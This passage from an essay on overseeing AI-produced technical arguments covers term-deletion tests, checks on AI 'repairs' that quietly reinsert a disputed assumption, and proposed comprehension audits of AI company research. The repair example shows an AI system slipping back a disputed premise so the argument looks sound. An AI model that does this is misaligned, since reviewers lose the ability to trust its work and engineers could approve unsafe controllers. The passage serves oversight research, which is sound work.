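The reviewer can counter both cases by treating all the words outside the base vocabulary as one group. The reviewer deletes every sentence that uses any of these words, then asks for one restatement of what the group contributed. Ten coined terms can form 1,023 groups, but the reviewer needs to test only the group of all ten to find out whether the terms jointly hide the assumption. Testing smaller groups can later show which terms hide it.

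Repairs are harder to check. Suppose the reviewer deletes the sentences about basin coherence and asks another AI system to repair what is left. It writes a fluent argument that includes the claim that "the simulated disturbances are typical of the plant". The concept now looks unnecessary because the conclusion follows without it, but the conclusion follows only because the repair put the disputed assumption back. GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of change when it corrected the faulty factorisation, although what it added was true.

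To prevent this, the reviewer should get a verdict on the damaged argument before asking anyone to repair it. A program that compares two texts can then list every sentence the repair added. Any added sentence that doesn't follow from the existing ones is a new premise, and if the argument needs a new premise, the conclusion no longer follows from what was left after the deletion. The reviewer could also ask for a repair that reaches the opposite conclusion. If the AI system can make the same fragments support "the controller is unsafe" just as easily, the content is coming from the repairs.

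### Requiring reviewers to understand

As an alternative, Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to require that people understand what they approve. Under their comprehension audits, independent auditors would monitor an AI company's research and choose some contributions to examine, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. The people responsible would then have to explain the work in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

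The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and be quite familiar with the main findings. Nobody would have to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the industry already knows. No single person would have to understand the whole contribution, as long as somebody in the team understood each key part. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depended on it until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit's right to release anything would be suspended and affected releases would be withdrawn. Teams could appeal these decisions.

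An audit could reveal things about a coined concept that the removal tests can't. An auditor could ask an engineer what basin coherence predicts about a new kind of pump, or which measurement would show that a controller lacks it. People can sound fluent while repeating jargon they don't understand, so the auditor should bar the term for at least part of the meeting. The engineer could also judge evidence like that in version D.

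The drawbacks are considerable. Engineers would have to spend time learning concepts that may turn out to add nothing to the argument, and a failed audit could hold up sound work. The burden would grow as more work is automated. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, which means that a person supervised and approved the results but didn't necessarily understand them.

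Auditing only a sample reduces overhead but leaves most contributions unexamined. Suppose a team doesn't understand 20 of its 100 contributions and auditors examine five at random. They have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, so sampling is a good way to discover that the team has a problem. But any particular contribution has a 95 percent chance of not being examined. If one argument decides whether a controller goes into a water plant, the operators can't rely on a sample to check it.

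Reviewers also need the authority to act on the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers must be able to recognise when to intervene and to do it, and that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. An operator who finds the disputed assumption in version A, or an engineer who passes an audit on version D, protects nobody if the plant's managers have already decided to install the controller.
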